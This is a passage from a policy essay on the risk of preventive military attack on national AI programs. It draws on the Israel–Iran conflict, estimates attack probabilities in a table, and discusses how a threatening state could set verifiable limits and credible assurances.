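Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) notes that data centers are large, easy to find and dependent on local power grids, and that replacing transformers and cooling systems can take months. An attack can also disrupt an AI program without hitting a data center. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) reports that the war cut off helium exports from Qatar, which produces about 38 percent of the world's supply. Chipmakers need helium, and the shortage affected Chinese companies as well as American ones.

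Iran gave a military reason for its strikes, not one about AI development. It argued that American technology companies' facilities were legitimate targets because they extended its enemies' power. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Amazon's cloud, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected it. The known disruption was to civilian services, including ride sharing and food delivery.

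Hitting a data center also added little to the risks Iran faced, because American and Israeli aircraft had begun bombing it the day before. A government that attacked a rival's AI laboratory in peacetime would be starting the conflict, and would face all of the retaliation that Iran was already suffering.

### How long a program would be in danger

Moving fast looks attractive to a threatened state because Israel took so long to attack. Israel launched one open campaign in the thirteen years from Netanyahu's speech to June 2025, which implies roughly a 7.7 percent chance of attack per year. If that chance were the same every year, a program would face about a 15 percent chance of attack over two years and 65 percent over thirteen.

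In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Depending on how much human oversight remained, that could come close to the fully automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja propose as a red line. At a constant 7.7 percent a year, the chance of an attack in the roughly fifteen months between December 2026 and March 2028 is about 10 percent. A government that trusted this figure would conclude that a fast program has about a 90 percent chance of finishing before anyone attacks it.

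The figure depends heavily on which years and attacks go into it.

| Period counted | Open campaigns | Chance per year | Chance over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 speech to June 2025 | 1 in about 13 years | 7.7% | 15% |
| February 2023, when Iran was well past the line, to June 2025 | 1 in 28 months | 43% | 67% |
| 2012 speech to December 2026 | 2 in about 14 years | 14% | 27% |

Even for the first row, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 36 percent a year, because the estimate is based on a single attack.

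A constant rate is also the wrong model for an attacker that waits until attacking is less risky. Suppose the chance of attack was 1 percent a year for twelve years, while Hezbollah was strong, and then rose to 85 percent in the thirteenth. The average is still about 7.5 percent a year, but the chance was not close to that in any single year. The chance of attack over two years would be about 2 percent at the lower rate and 98 percent at the higher one. A planner who used 15 percent for both would overestimate the first about sevenfold and underestimate the second more than sixfold.

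The 2026 war fits this pattern. If the chance of a campaign had stayed constant at 7.7 percent a year, the chance of another one within eight months of the June 2025 ceasefire would have been about 5 percent. But Israel and the United States attacked again within that time, because most of the conditions that had made the first attack possible were still in place.

For an AI program, the dangerous period might be the same fifteen months in which the state hoped to finish it. The RAND paper quoted by Clark finds that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. A project close to automating its own research would encourage all of those beliefs. The attacker might also decide faster than Israel did. *Infinite Potential*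 (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought there was an advantage in getting AGI first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures.

The threat of nuclear retaliation could bring the chance of open attack back down, perhaps far below 7.7 percent a year. Covert sabotage could be many times more likely than open attack. The Iranian calculation shows how a long quiet period can mislead a planner, but the 10 percent figure is not a reliable forecast for an AI program.

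### What a threatener would have to do differently

Israel's threats gave Iran little reason to stop at any particular point. A government that wanted to restrain a rival's AI program, and not just reserve the right to attack it, would first need a line that both sides could recognize. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power without a rival's cooperation. It also proposes building a data center that outsiders could fully verify.

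The threatener would also have to respond sooner. A 28-month delay is nearly twice as long as the time left before OpenAI's target date. A rival would learn more from a small penalty within weeks of crossing a line than from a large attack years later, provided the threatener named the penalty beforehand and could bear the consequences of carrying it out. Mueller observes that some threats are believable without special effort because carrying them out would be in the threatener's own interest. That might be true of cutting off chip exports, but it is plainly not true of bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centers.

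The threatening state would also need to make a believable promise, so it would have to avoid attacking just before scheduled talks. Mueller suggests that rewards tend to work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side would gain much by breaking the agreement. A single concession followed by a vague assurance would look too much like what Washington offered Tehran.

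The leading country would have to give assurances about its own program too. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that rivals could live with another country's superintelligence if that country could somehow guarantee not to use it to dominate them. But nobody could enforce the guarantee once that country had a decisive advantage, so it would have to accept limits before then. Israel never faced this problem, because it wasn't asking Iran to trust an Israeli program that might soon make Iran defenseless.

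The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion, according to CNAS. Mueller also advises a country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Washington may find this advice the hardest to follow, because AI companies have far more influence than the government over what people expect from AGI, and they attract investors by promising that it will change everything.
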